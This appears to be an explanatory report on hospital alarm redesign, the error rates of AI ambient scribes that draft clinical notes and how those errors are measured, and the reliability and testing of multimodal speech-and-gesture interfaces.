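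The staff's comments match these results. In *Anesthesia Providers’ Perspectives on the Redesigned Philips Acoustic Alarm System* (2026), Gasciauskaite, Senn and colleagues analysed what the same people wrote before and after the change. In comments on how they felt about the sounds, positive reactions rose from 27% to 52%, but complaints that the alarms didn't work well also rose, from 12% to 23%. Of the comments on what they would change, 32% were requests for clearer differences between alarms, up from 10%.

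The Philips redesign did not use auditory icons, although the international standard for medical alarms has recommended them since 2020. An icon might be pleasant and easy to recognise, because its meaning doesn't depend on small differences in pitch and timing. But Hunn and colleagues say the evidence for icons comes from experiments and simulations, since hospitals don't yet use them in patient monitoring.

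### A better signal for too many alarms

Philips changed how its alarms sound but not what sets them off, so the Zurich staff heard just as many unnecessary ones. Gasciauskaite and colleagues conclude that the redesign did not address alarm overload. Before the change, one participant wrote that most alarms were "artifacts or clinically irrelevant".

Sending alarms to a wearable reduces how many each person gets. Suppose ten patients share an intensive care ward and each sets off 700 alarms a day. Everyone on the ward hears 7,000 a day, or nearly five a minute. If each alarm went silently to the responsible nurse's wristband, a nurse with two patients would feel about one a minute. The ward would be much quieter, but if most of those alarms needed no action, the nurse would probably learn to ignore the wristband too.

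Reducing false alarms requires changes to the monitoring itself. Andrade and colleagues list better signal filtering, different monitor settings and more frequent replacement of the electrodes on the patient's skin, which trigger false alarms when they come loose. Another suggestion from Zurich was to show low-priority alarms only on the screen. That would reduce noise, but staff would have to look at the monitor more often to catch those alarms. Many of the Zurich staff were uneasy about an operating room without any alarm sounds, partly because they expected to spend more time watching the screen.

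## What errors arise when an AI listens and writes the medical record?

Ambient scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, leave out things the patient said, get drug names wrong, and record examinations that never happened. An August 2026 audit of three products confirmed errors in about one draft in three. On a sample of the same drafts, the share with confirmed errors rose from 28% to 97% when the reviewing AI followed more lenient instructions. Clinicians have to catch these errors before signing the note, but there is very little research on how often they do.

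### From conversation to signed note

A typical scribe works in five steps:

1. A phone or computer records the consultation.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into text.
3. The software works out who said what.
4. A language model picks out what matters medically and summarises it.
5. The model arranges the summary under the usual headings, such as history, examination and plan, as a draft note.

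An AI scribe drafts the note, and the clinician edits and signs it. Nobody gives the scribe commands, so it has to select what belongs in the record. A surgeon who asks for a scan by voice sees a wrong result almost at once, but a scribe's mistake goes unnoticed until someone reads the note closely.

Clinicians who write their own notes have to remember the visit and decide what to include. When an AI scribe writes the note, they check the finished text against their memory. Medical Economics (2026) describes this task as catching a rare, serious error in a stack of notes that all look fine.

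### Which step produces which error

Most of the examples in the table come from the August audit by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *One note in three*. The example about the spouse comes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis, which Taylor (2026) describes in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*.

| Step | Error | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
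| Recording | Inaudible speech | The recording didn't catch the patient's name, and the note called them "Gemzar", a chemotherapy brand |
| Transcription | Misheard drug | Cetraben, a skin moisturiser, became cetirizine, an allergy drug taken by mouth |
| Attribution | Wrong person | The note listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's |
| Summary | Omission | The doctor told the patient it looked like gastroenteritis, but the note gave no diagnosis |
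| Summary | Invention | The note of a telephone consultation described a physical examination |
| Summary | Plan recorded as done | The patient still had to arrange a heart tracing, but the note said the clinic had done it that day |
| Summary | Withdrawn plan recorded as done | The doctor proposed a thumb splint, then chose a wrist brace instead, and the note said "Thumb spica applied" |

A finished note doesn't show at which step an error arose, so the step must be inferred from the kind of mistake. In one case, the note replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. The AI could have misheard "ibuprofen" or made up the mention of nifedipine.

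Several steps can also combine to make an error worse. A patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer to a question about allergies, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. That error could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

Two products made the splint errors, all in a single consultation. The errors show that a scribe can treat a withdrawn remark as the final decision, but not how often this happens.

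AI scribes can copy an interpreter's mistakes into the medical record. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated visits in which an interpreter made 20 mistakes, 10 when interpreting the patient and 10 when interpreting the clinician. One product repeated 11 of the mistakes in the note, and the other repeated 12. They repeated 8 and 10 of the mistakes in interpreting the patient, but only 3 and 2 of those in interpreting the clinician, probably because the recording also included the clinician's own words.

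An AI scribe also can't record what nobody says aloud. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University, told Federal Practitioner that examination findings the clinician notices but doesn't mention tend to be missing from the record.

### The trial of 238 physicians

Hospitals adopt AI scribes mainly to save time and reduce burnout. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a randomised trial in the journal NEJM AI, assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. The trial ran for two months from November 2024.

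| | Microsoft DAX Copilot | Nabla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of visits in which physicians used it | 33.5% | 29.5% |
| Change in time spent on notes, compared with usual care | −1.7% (not significant) | −9.5% |
| How often physicians noticed clinically significant inaccuracies (five-point scale) | 2.7 | 2.8 |

The time saved was modest, and only Nabla's saving was statistically significant. Physicians used the scribes in about a third of visits, so the saving per scribe-drafted note could be larger. Both scribe groups reported less exhaustion and a lighter workload than the control group, but they knew they had a scribe, which may have influenced their answers.

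Physicians' ratings for inaccuracies correspond to "occasionally". The trial recorded one mild adverse event. Neither result is strong evidence about safety, because the trial relied on surveys and didn't compare notes with recordings. Physicians could report only the errors they had noticed, and an error in a note may not harm anyone until another doctor relies on it months later.

### AI drafts against clinicians' own notes

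Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration compared notes that 11 AI tools and 18 clinicians wrote from recordings of five simulated primary care visits, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes were written by AI, scored them on ten aspects of quality, for a maximum of 50 points.

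Clinicians scored higher than the AI tools on every visit and on all ten aspects, including accuracy. The gap was largest for a patient with back pain, where clinicians scored 43.8 points and the AI tools scored 20.3.

According to NEJM Clinician, two of the visits had speakers with accents, one had background noise, and one had both speakers wearing masks. Federal Practitioner reports wider gaps for the visits with noise and masks. That makes sense for a system that depends on audio, but with only one visit for each of these two conditions, the study can't separate the effect of a mask from the difficulty of that particular case.

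The comparison probably favored the clinicians, who worked from a recording without a patient to look after or a full waiting room. It also tested unedited AI drafts, which doctors are supposed to correct before they enter the record. Fox and colleagues cite a scribe company's study that found invented information in 31% of the company's AI drafts, but also in 20% of physicians' own notes on the same visits.

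### Reports from real clinics

In the UC Davis pilot, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18%, invented material in 11.5%, and misattributed or accidentally included material in 9.3%. In 19 drafts (5.3%), they judged that an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One of these drafts wrongly said that the patient had diabetes, and another left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

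The physicians had volunteered for the pilot and judged notes on their own patients from memory. They could count an omission only if they remembered what was missing, so the true rate could well be higher.

*Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines what users report unprompted. At a large US hospital system, 470 physicians used the Abridge scribe in 50,123 visits and left 467 written comments. Excluding comments unrelated to safety, the largest group (18.5%) concerned wrong drug names, doses or instructions. Another 9.5% concerned confusion over who had said what or who was present.

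These are percentages of complaints, not of notes. One physician wrote 151 of the comments, and 415 physicians wrote none. If Abridge omitted things as often as the UC Davis scribe did, about 9,000 of the visits would have produced a draft with an omission. Dai and colleagues point out that physicians may fix an error without reporting it, so a hospital can't treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its scribe is accurate.

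### Ontario's approved scribes

The province of Ontario tested scribes before approving them for doctors to buy. Each company received the same two simulated recordings and sent back the notes its product had written. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes what medical evaluators found in the notes from the 20 approved companies:

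- 9 products invented information, such as a statement that there were "no masses found".
- 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

The province approved these products because accuracy counted for little in the scoring. Accuracy made up 4% of the score, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario, and a company could score zero on accuracy and still pass.

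Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate* reports that Ontario's procurement minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors had occurred in testing, not in use with patients. That is true, but the test was easier than a real clinic. The companies produced the notes on their own premises, without a live demonstration, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. Two recordings are too few to estimate an error rate, but 12 wrong drugs across 20 approved products is still a poor result.

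### The audit of 142 consultations

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. They used 57 recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 American outpatient visits, and 40 consultations they wrote themselves, some with details scribes tend to mishandle. One product wrote two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

AI models did most of the checking:

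1. A model searched every note 12 times, mostly for one type of error at a time, and listed 13,678 possible errors.
2. It discarded the less important ones, which left 5,898.
3. Two models from different companies compared each remaining item with the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defend doing so. A third model settled disagreements.
4. This left 618 confirmed findings, in 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%).

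Fox and colleagues estimate that the findings represent about 265 separate errors, because many were duplicates. Two physicians, one of them independent of the study, checked small random samples and agreed with 32 of 33 findings.

The scribes worked without patient records, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding errors that involve invented identities and dates lowers the share to 24.8%. The scribes made errors in fewer of the notes from consultations the researchers wrote themselves than in the other notes, so those consultations did not inflate the result.

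### Why published error rates differ so widely

In the most useful part of the audit, Fox and colleagues tested their own method. They had one of the models review 1,295 of the possible errors, from 115 notes, a second time with the same evidence but different instructions. The model confirmed 9.3% of them the first time, when it was told to reject any it defensibly could, and 79.0% the second time, when it was told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected.

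The table compares these results with those of two studies that relied on people, the UC Davis pilot and *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025). In the second study, junior doctors read scripts of real visits aloud to two AI scribes and then checked the drafts for errors.

| Study | Drafts | Who judged them | Drafts with at least one error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biro | 44 | Junior doctors who had just read out the script | 70% |
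| Taylor | 356 | The physician who had seen the patient | 32% |
| Fox and colleagues, main result | 565 | Two strict AI models, with a third for disagreements | 31% |
| Fox and colleagues, sample | 115 | Claude Opus 5, strict | 28% |
| Fox and colleagues, sample | The same 115 | GPT-5.5, equally strict instructions | 55% |
| Fox and colleagues, sample | The same 115 | Claude Opus 5, lenient | 97% |

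The difference between 31% and 70% therefore doesn't show that one study tested better scribes than the other. A hospital told that a product has a 5% error rate needs to know what counted as an error and who counted the errors.

The physicians' answers suggest that the strict standard misses real problems, though Fox and colleagues don't claim that either standard is right. The researchers showed the physicians 13 important-looking items without telling them that the strict models had rejected these, and the physicians judged all 13 to be genuine errors. However, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw in total, so they may simply have tended to agree that anything they were shown was an error.

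Studies also count errors differently. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in three earlier studies, but only 23% in the August audit, whose strict models rejected most suspected omissions. The results are much closer when measured as a share of notes. The audit confirmed omissions in 15.4% of notes, and the UC Davis physicians reported them in 18%.

### Do clinicians catch the errors?

Fox and colleagues report that in Great Britain, an AI scribe that summarises a consultation doesn't count as a medical device, on the grounds that a clinician reviews the summary. Ontario's doctors have guidelines on reviewing drafts, but the Auditor General found that the approved scribes weren't required to make doctors confirm they had reviewed them.

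None of these studies measured how many errors remain after a clinician signs the note. Taylor Anderson, who led an earlier comparison of five scribes, told Federal Practitioner that there was no research on the edited note that goes into the record.

How much physicians edit AI-drafted notes may indicate how carefully they check them. Across 960 notes at UC Davis, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Many of the untouched notes may have been fine, since physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, though Medical Economics treats them as a warning sign of overreliance. The range between physicians is more worrying, since their average edits ran from 1.9% of the words to 69.3%. Some of that difference is probably style, but some physicians may be checking much less than others.

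The closest test of error-catching involved a different task, reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper to the audit, cites an experiment in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors deliberately placed in such messages.

Suppose a doctor sees 20 patients a day, a third of the drafts contain one error each, and the doctor catches errors at that rate. Between four and five notes a day would go into the record with an error. This is only a rough illustration, because it combines results from different tasks. Klang (2026) points out that other clinicians and AI tools copy and summarise signed notes, which can spread an error to people who never heard the consultation.

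### Why an omission is harder to see

A reader can spot an invented detail by recognising that it is wrong, but Biro explains that spotting an omission requires the clinician to recall what was left out, which gets harder after several more patients. In the UC Davis pilot, physicians typically rated a draft about four hours after the visit, and a quarter of the ratings came more than 21 hours after it. Omissions are also hard to notice because the rest of the note reads smoothly.

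This explanation is plausible, but the experiment with patient messages doesn't support it, because physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. Those physicians may have been able to reread the patient's message, though, while a doctor checking a scribe's draft often has to rely on memory. The gap between how often doctors catch omissions and other errors could therefore be larger with scribes, but nobody has measured it.

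AI checkers are worse at detecting omissions than additions or alterations. In the companion paper, Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and asked AI models to grade each note against the transcript. They then measured how well each checker gave the flawed note the lower grade, with 50% being no better than chance. Eight versions of the checker scored 79% to 94% when the error was an addition or alteration, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission.

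The checkers improved when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of the complete ones, while another caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. Both still missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact somewhere else.

A clinician could use this method by writing down the diagnosis, any change of medication and the next steps before opening the draft. Checking the draft against these notes would make some omissions easier to find, but writing them would take some of the time that the scribe was meant to save.

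## Does combining several channels make an interface more reliable?

Combining two channels can greatly reduce missed commands or false activations, but the simplest rules for combining them reduce one and increase the other. The gain also shrinks when both channels fail for the same reason, such as a chaotic emergency, a flat battery or a single AI model that misinterprets both. In experiments around 2000, combining speech with pen gestures corrected many of the errors in each, but studies of combined interfaces are far too small to show a failure rate below one in 1,000 commands. Most of these systems use AI to interpret the person's input.

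### Early and late fusion

In late fusion, a separate recogniser interprets each channel, and the software then combines their guesses. In early fusion, the software merges the signals before interpreting them. Dritsas and colleagues also stress timing, because the system can use a pointing gesture to work out what "that one" means only if it matches the gesture to the right moment in the sentence.

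Current AI models that accept sound, images and text tend to merge them early. According to *CAD* (2026), they convert everything into one shared representation, with sound and video interleaved along a common timeline. This preserves details that would be lost if each channel were interpreted separately, such as lips closing just as a muffled consonant begins. But it makes it harder to see what each channel contributed.

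Adding lip-reading can make speech recognition more reliable in noise. *Adapting Speech Foundation Models for Unified Multimodal Speech Recognition* (2025) found that recognisers using sound alone got worse quickly as noise increased, while those that also used video lost less accuracy. Background chatter was the hardest noise for all of them. In loud restaurant chatter, *Read My Lips* (2026) reports 51% of words wrong with lip-reading, against 95% with software that only cleaned up the sound. Even the lower error rate is too high for the system to be usable.

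Results are much better in less extreme noise. The system in *Robust LLM-based Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with Sparse Modality Alignment* (2026) relies more on video as the sound gets worse. It got 1.7% of words wrong when noise and speech were equally strong, and 12.9% when the noise had ten times the power. A cabin camera could film the speaker's lips in a car, but a surgical mask hides them.

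### How speech and gesture correct each other

The classic evidence comes from QuickSet, a system for controlling maps by speaking and drawing with a pen. Oviatt (2000), in *Taming Recognition Errors with a Multimodal Interface*, gives an example of its late fusion:

1. A user said "zoom out" and drew a checkmark.
2. The speech recogniser ranked "zoom out" only fourth among its guesses.
3. The gesture recogniser identified the checkmark correctly.
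4. The three phrases ranked higher made sense only with a circle or a question mark. Neither was among the gesture guesses, so the software discarded those phrases and zoomed out.

In the first of two experiments, eight native English speakers and eight non-native speakers each gave 100 commands. This kind of correction fixed one command in eight, and the speech error rate was 41% lower than with speech alone. The non-native speakers benefited most. The speech recogniser did much worse with them, but once the channels were combined, their results no longer differed significantly from those of the native speakers.

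The second experiment compared a quiet room with a walk through a cafeteria. Fusion cut errors by 19% with a noise-cancelling microphone and by 35% with a built-in one, so it again helped most where speech recognition was weakest.

These figures don't transfer directly to a car or an operating room. QuickSet's users spoke and drew for every command, and each input carried part of the meaning. If a driver says "turn up the volume" without gesturing, the software has no second input to check the words against. Pen strokes on a tablet are probably also easier to recognise than hand movements in the air, and today's speech recognisers make fewer errors, so there are fewer for a second input to correct.

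A more recent experiment found less benefit for accuracy. In *IntenBot* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the language model GPT-4o received a transcript of the user's speech and a list of objects the user might be looking or pointing at. Twelve people in a virtual house instructed a robot and chose the right instruction from nine suggestions. When they mixed speech, gaze and pointing freely, they were about as accurate as with full spoken commands, but they used fewer words and reported less mental demand. When trained to say as little as possible, they failed on the first attempt significantly more often than when they mixed channels freely.

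### Acting on either channel, or only on both

Channels can also duplicate each other, so that each carries the whole command. Suppose that a surgeon gives every command by both voice and gesture. Each recogniser misses 5% of commands, and each falsely detects one on 1% of the occasions when there is none. (That 1% keeps the arithmetic simple, but it would be far too high for a system that checks for commands every second of an operation.) If the errors are independent, the results depend on the rule:

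| Rule | Missed commands | False activations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use one channel | 5% | 1% |
| Act if either channel detects the command | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% | 1 − 0.99² = 1.99% |
| Act only if both channels detect it | 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% |

A surgeon who gives 40 commands per operation would have to repeat about one command every ten operations under the "either" rule, and about four per operation under the "both" rule. The "either" rule therefore suits an emergency stop, where missing a command is worse than acting on a false one. The "both" rule makes more sense for switching on a cutting instrument.

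Software can do better than both rules by combining the recognisers' confidence scores. A very clear spoken command can then make up for a blurred gesture, while two weak matches are not enough.

### When one cause disables both channels

Independence is a generous assumption. Suppose that one shared cause disables both channels 1% of the time, and that this 1% is part of each channel's 5%. Each channel then misses about 4.04% of the remaining commands for reasons of its own (0.04 ÷ 0.99). Under the "either" rule, the share of missed commands becomes:

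0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404² ≈ 0.0116, or about 1.2%

That is still much lower than 5%, but nearly five times the 0.25% in the table. A third channel with the same weakness would only bring it down to about 1.0%.

Failures that affect every channel can also occur in one unbroken stretch. If they take up one percent of a two-hour operation, the surgeon could go 72 seconds without a working channel.

False activations can share a cause too, because people gesture while they talk. A surgeon who points at a lamp and asks a colleague to move it might trigger both recognisers. If such moments account for 0.1 percentage points of each channel's 1% false-activation rate, the rate under the "both" rule rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%.

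An emergency combines noise and stress. In noise, people speak louder and more slowly and change their pitch, which makes their speech harder for software to recognise. Oviatt describes this response, the Lombard effect, as a reflex that training can't remove. Noise alone shouldn't affect gestures, and QuickSet recognised pen strokes as well in the cafeteria as in the quiet room. But mental load can affect them. In an earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues, a demanding colour-and-word task interfered with both looking and pointing, although the researchers had expected pointing to remain available.

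Channels can also fail together because they share hardware. If gesture recognition, gaze tracking and lip-reading all depend on one camera, poor light can make all three fail. *OpenZilo* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart ring that picks up speech through microphones and gestures through a motion sensor, so a person can control a robot with either. Both channels depend on the same small battery and Bluetooth connection. Systems that send speech and gestures to a model in the cloud lose both when the network fails.

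A second input channel also can't fix errors that occur after recognition. With the ring, the robot carried out 90.4% of spoken commands, a smaller share than the software recognised.

People can also deceive microphones and cameras deliberately, and a second channel helps only if the attacker can't deceive that one too.

### A paper map that outlasts the computer

Designers can avoid some shared failures by making one channel work without the computer. In *Tangible Multimodal Interfaces For Safety-Critical Applications*, Cohen and McGee (2004) argued for this approach for people who still preferred paper, including military officers, doctors and air-traffic controllers. Their main argument for reliability was that physical objects and computers fail in different ways.

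One example is Rasa, a system for tracking military units. An officer drew a unit's symbol on a sticky note and stuck it on a paper map, and could also name the unit aloud. Sensors under the paper and a speech recogniser kept a digital copy of the map up to date. The researchers deliberately crashed Rasa during exercises while reports kept arriving, and the officers kept moving notes. When the computer restarted, it projected the old positions onto the paper map, so the officers could see what had changed and correct the digital copy.

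*Comparing Paper and Tangible, Multimodal Tools* (McGee, Cohen and colleagues, 2002) reports that users found Rasa at least as easy as paper, and that the only noticeable extra work was correcting recognition errors. Cohen and McGee also describe a hospital version, in which doctors fill in paper forms with a digital pen and the paper can serve as the definitive record. They say a hospital was testing an early version but give no results.

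Paper works as a backup for these tasks because it holds all the information the person needs, but it can't replace a machine that has to act. The closest equivalent for an operating lamp is a handle that still moves the lamp when the software crashes.

### When the channels disagree

If two channels each miss 5% of real commands independently, exactly one of them detects a given command 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). That is about four of a surgeon's 40 commands, so designers have to decide in advance what the system should do when only one channel detects a command.

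When channels disagree, what the system should do depends on the harm an error could cause, as it does with a single channel. If the action is easy to undo, the system can follow the channel that is more reliable in the current conditions, but it should ask before taking an irreversible action. Agreement between channels is less reassuring than it seems, because a shared cause can make both wrong in the same way.

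IntenBot's instructions to the language model gave speech priority over gaze and pointing, and the user then confirmed the command. This fixed priority is reasonable in a quiet room but poor in a noisy one. Oviatt suggested adjusting the weight of each channel as the noise changes.

When channels conflict, a model that merges them early may resolve the conflict without reporting it, and current models often resolve it badly. *C³PO* (2026) tested models on conflicting video, sound, images and text. Leading models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro did far worse than people, and smaller open models often failed almost completely. *Seeing What Should Be Heard* (2026) tested cases where the sound conflicted with the picture and the sound was correct. One model followed the sound 43% of the time, and 61% after training on examples designed to correct the problem.

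Models also weigh evidence differently depending on whether a channel shows something directly or states it in words. *Tri-PvP* (2026) tested this with 8,000 items. Most models gave more weight to images that showed something than to images that stated it, but with sound they gave more weight to spoken statements than to direct evidence. Such a model might report that a pump is off because a voice said so, even though the pump can be heard running. These tests used questions about clips and pictures, so they don't show how often a car or surgical robot would make this mistake.

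Designers can make the disagreement between channels visible again. *Omni-Woodpecker* (2026) runs the same model on the sound, video and text separately, then on all three together, and compares the answers. When the evidence doesn't clearly favor one answer, it leaves the original unchanged. That may be acceptable for describing a video, but a machine about to do something irreversible should ask the user instead. The extra runs also take computing time, and all four depend on the same model.

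### What it costs to switch channels

Many products let users choose a channel instead of combining several. Users can then switch channels after an error, and Oviatt found that this usually solves the problem because speech and pen recognisers confuse different things. Euro NCAP's fallback requirement for voice control is based on the same idea.

Switching between input channels takes time, even when nothing has gone wrong. In *Investigating the effects of modality switches on driver distraction and interaction efficiency* (Roider, Rümelin and colleagues, 2019), 18 people kept a drifting line centred on a screen, as a stand-in for driving, while they moved or described shapes by touch or speech. Alternating between the two added about 0.5 seconds to each task. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres in that time.

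Switching tasks also cost about 0.5 seconds, but switching task and channel together cost hardly more (0.56 seconds). Choosing the right channel saved much more than that:

| Task | Touch | Speech |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving shapes | 4.0 s | 6.8 s |
| Describing a shape | 6.5 s | 4.2 s |

Using touch for moving and speech for describing was therefore faster than using either channel for both tasks. Letting a driver find restaurants by voice and then pick one on the car's map should save time, although the driver has to look at the map.

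Switching channels after a failure probably adds a delay of more than half a second, because the person first has to notice that nothing happened and may repeat the command before switching. Roider and colleagues didn't test this, because participants knew which channel to use and an experimenter, rather than a speech recogniser, carried out the spoken commands.

### About 3,000 trials without an error

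Suppose that a manufacturer wants to show, with 95% confidence, that a combined interface fails less than once in 1,000 commands. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.999ⁿ. The test has to be long enough for that chance to fall to 5%:

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The manufacturer therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a single failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,700. The interface also has to be considerably more reliable than claimed to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 2,000 commands would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time.

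| Trials without an error | Highest plausible failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 15 | 18% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Published studies are much smaller. Ding and colleagues ran 250 trials per channel with ten people, and the robot failed the task 24 times with speech and 28 times with gestures. Liu and colleagues collected 336 trials from 12 people across four ways of giving commands. *Usability Assessments for Augmented Reality Head-Mounted Displays in Open Surgery* (2023), a review that also covers related displays, found a median of ten participants per study. Wachs and colleagues note that comparable studies of touchless control used 10 to 15 people, partly because neurosurgeons have little time.

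Running more trials doesn't fully make up for testing only a few people. Even if twelve people each give 250 commands, a recogniser that handles one speaker's accent poorly will fail repeatedly for that speaker. If a system fails for 5% of users, a group of 15 has a 46% chance of including none of them.

### What medical-device testing asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that manufacturers test the final design with at least 15 people from each group of users. Surgeons and nurses would count as separate groups if they did different tasks with the device. Outsourced Pharma (2019) reports that IEC 62366-2, the companion to the international usability engineering standard IEC 62366-1, also suggests 15 people per group for the final test, and five to eight for tests during development.

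The sample size of 15 comes largely from a study of 60 people using one piece of software. Random groups of 15 found 97% of the software's known problems on average, and every group found at least 90%. FDA calls this kind of testing primarily qualitative. Observers watch people use the device, ask them about every error and near miss, and look for the part of the design that caused it. FDA says the purpose is not to measure how often an error happens.

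A test with fifteen people can reveal that users don't understand a confirmation pedal, but it is very unlikely to reveal a rare recognition failure. If each person gives one command, a failure that affects one command in 1,000 has about a 1.5% chance of appearing.

FDA revised the guidance in August 2026. The consultancy Research Collective says the revision mainly updated definitions and documentation and left the process largely unchanged, so the minimum of 15 probably still applies. Separate guidance from May 2026 covers what companies have to submit. FDA staff Fiala and Maiorana (2026) explain in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* that FDA is likely to want test results when a mistake could cause serious harm and the interface is complex or has a history of errors.

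In one example, a company improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions but doesn't change the user interface, so it doesn't need to submit new usability tests. A company that installed a new speech recogniser would probably need to submit them, because the revised guidance counts a device's logic as part of its interface.

Manufacturers can measure recognition separately by playing thousands of recorded commands to the software, which is much cheaper than recruiting that many surgeons. The recordings have to be made in realistic conditions, because people in a quiet studio don't change their speech as they would in noise (the Lombard effect). To find shared causes of failure, manufacturers also need to record speech and gestures at the same time, including during emergencies. Testing each channel on its own would give the 5% figures but wouldn't show how often both fail together.
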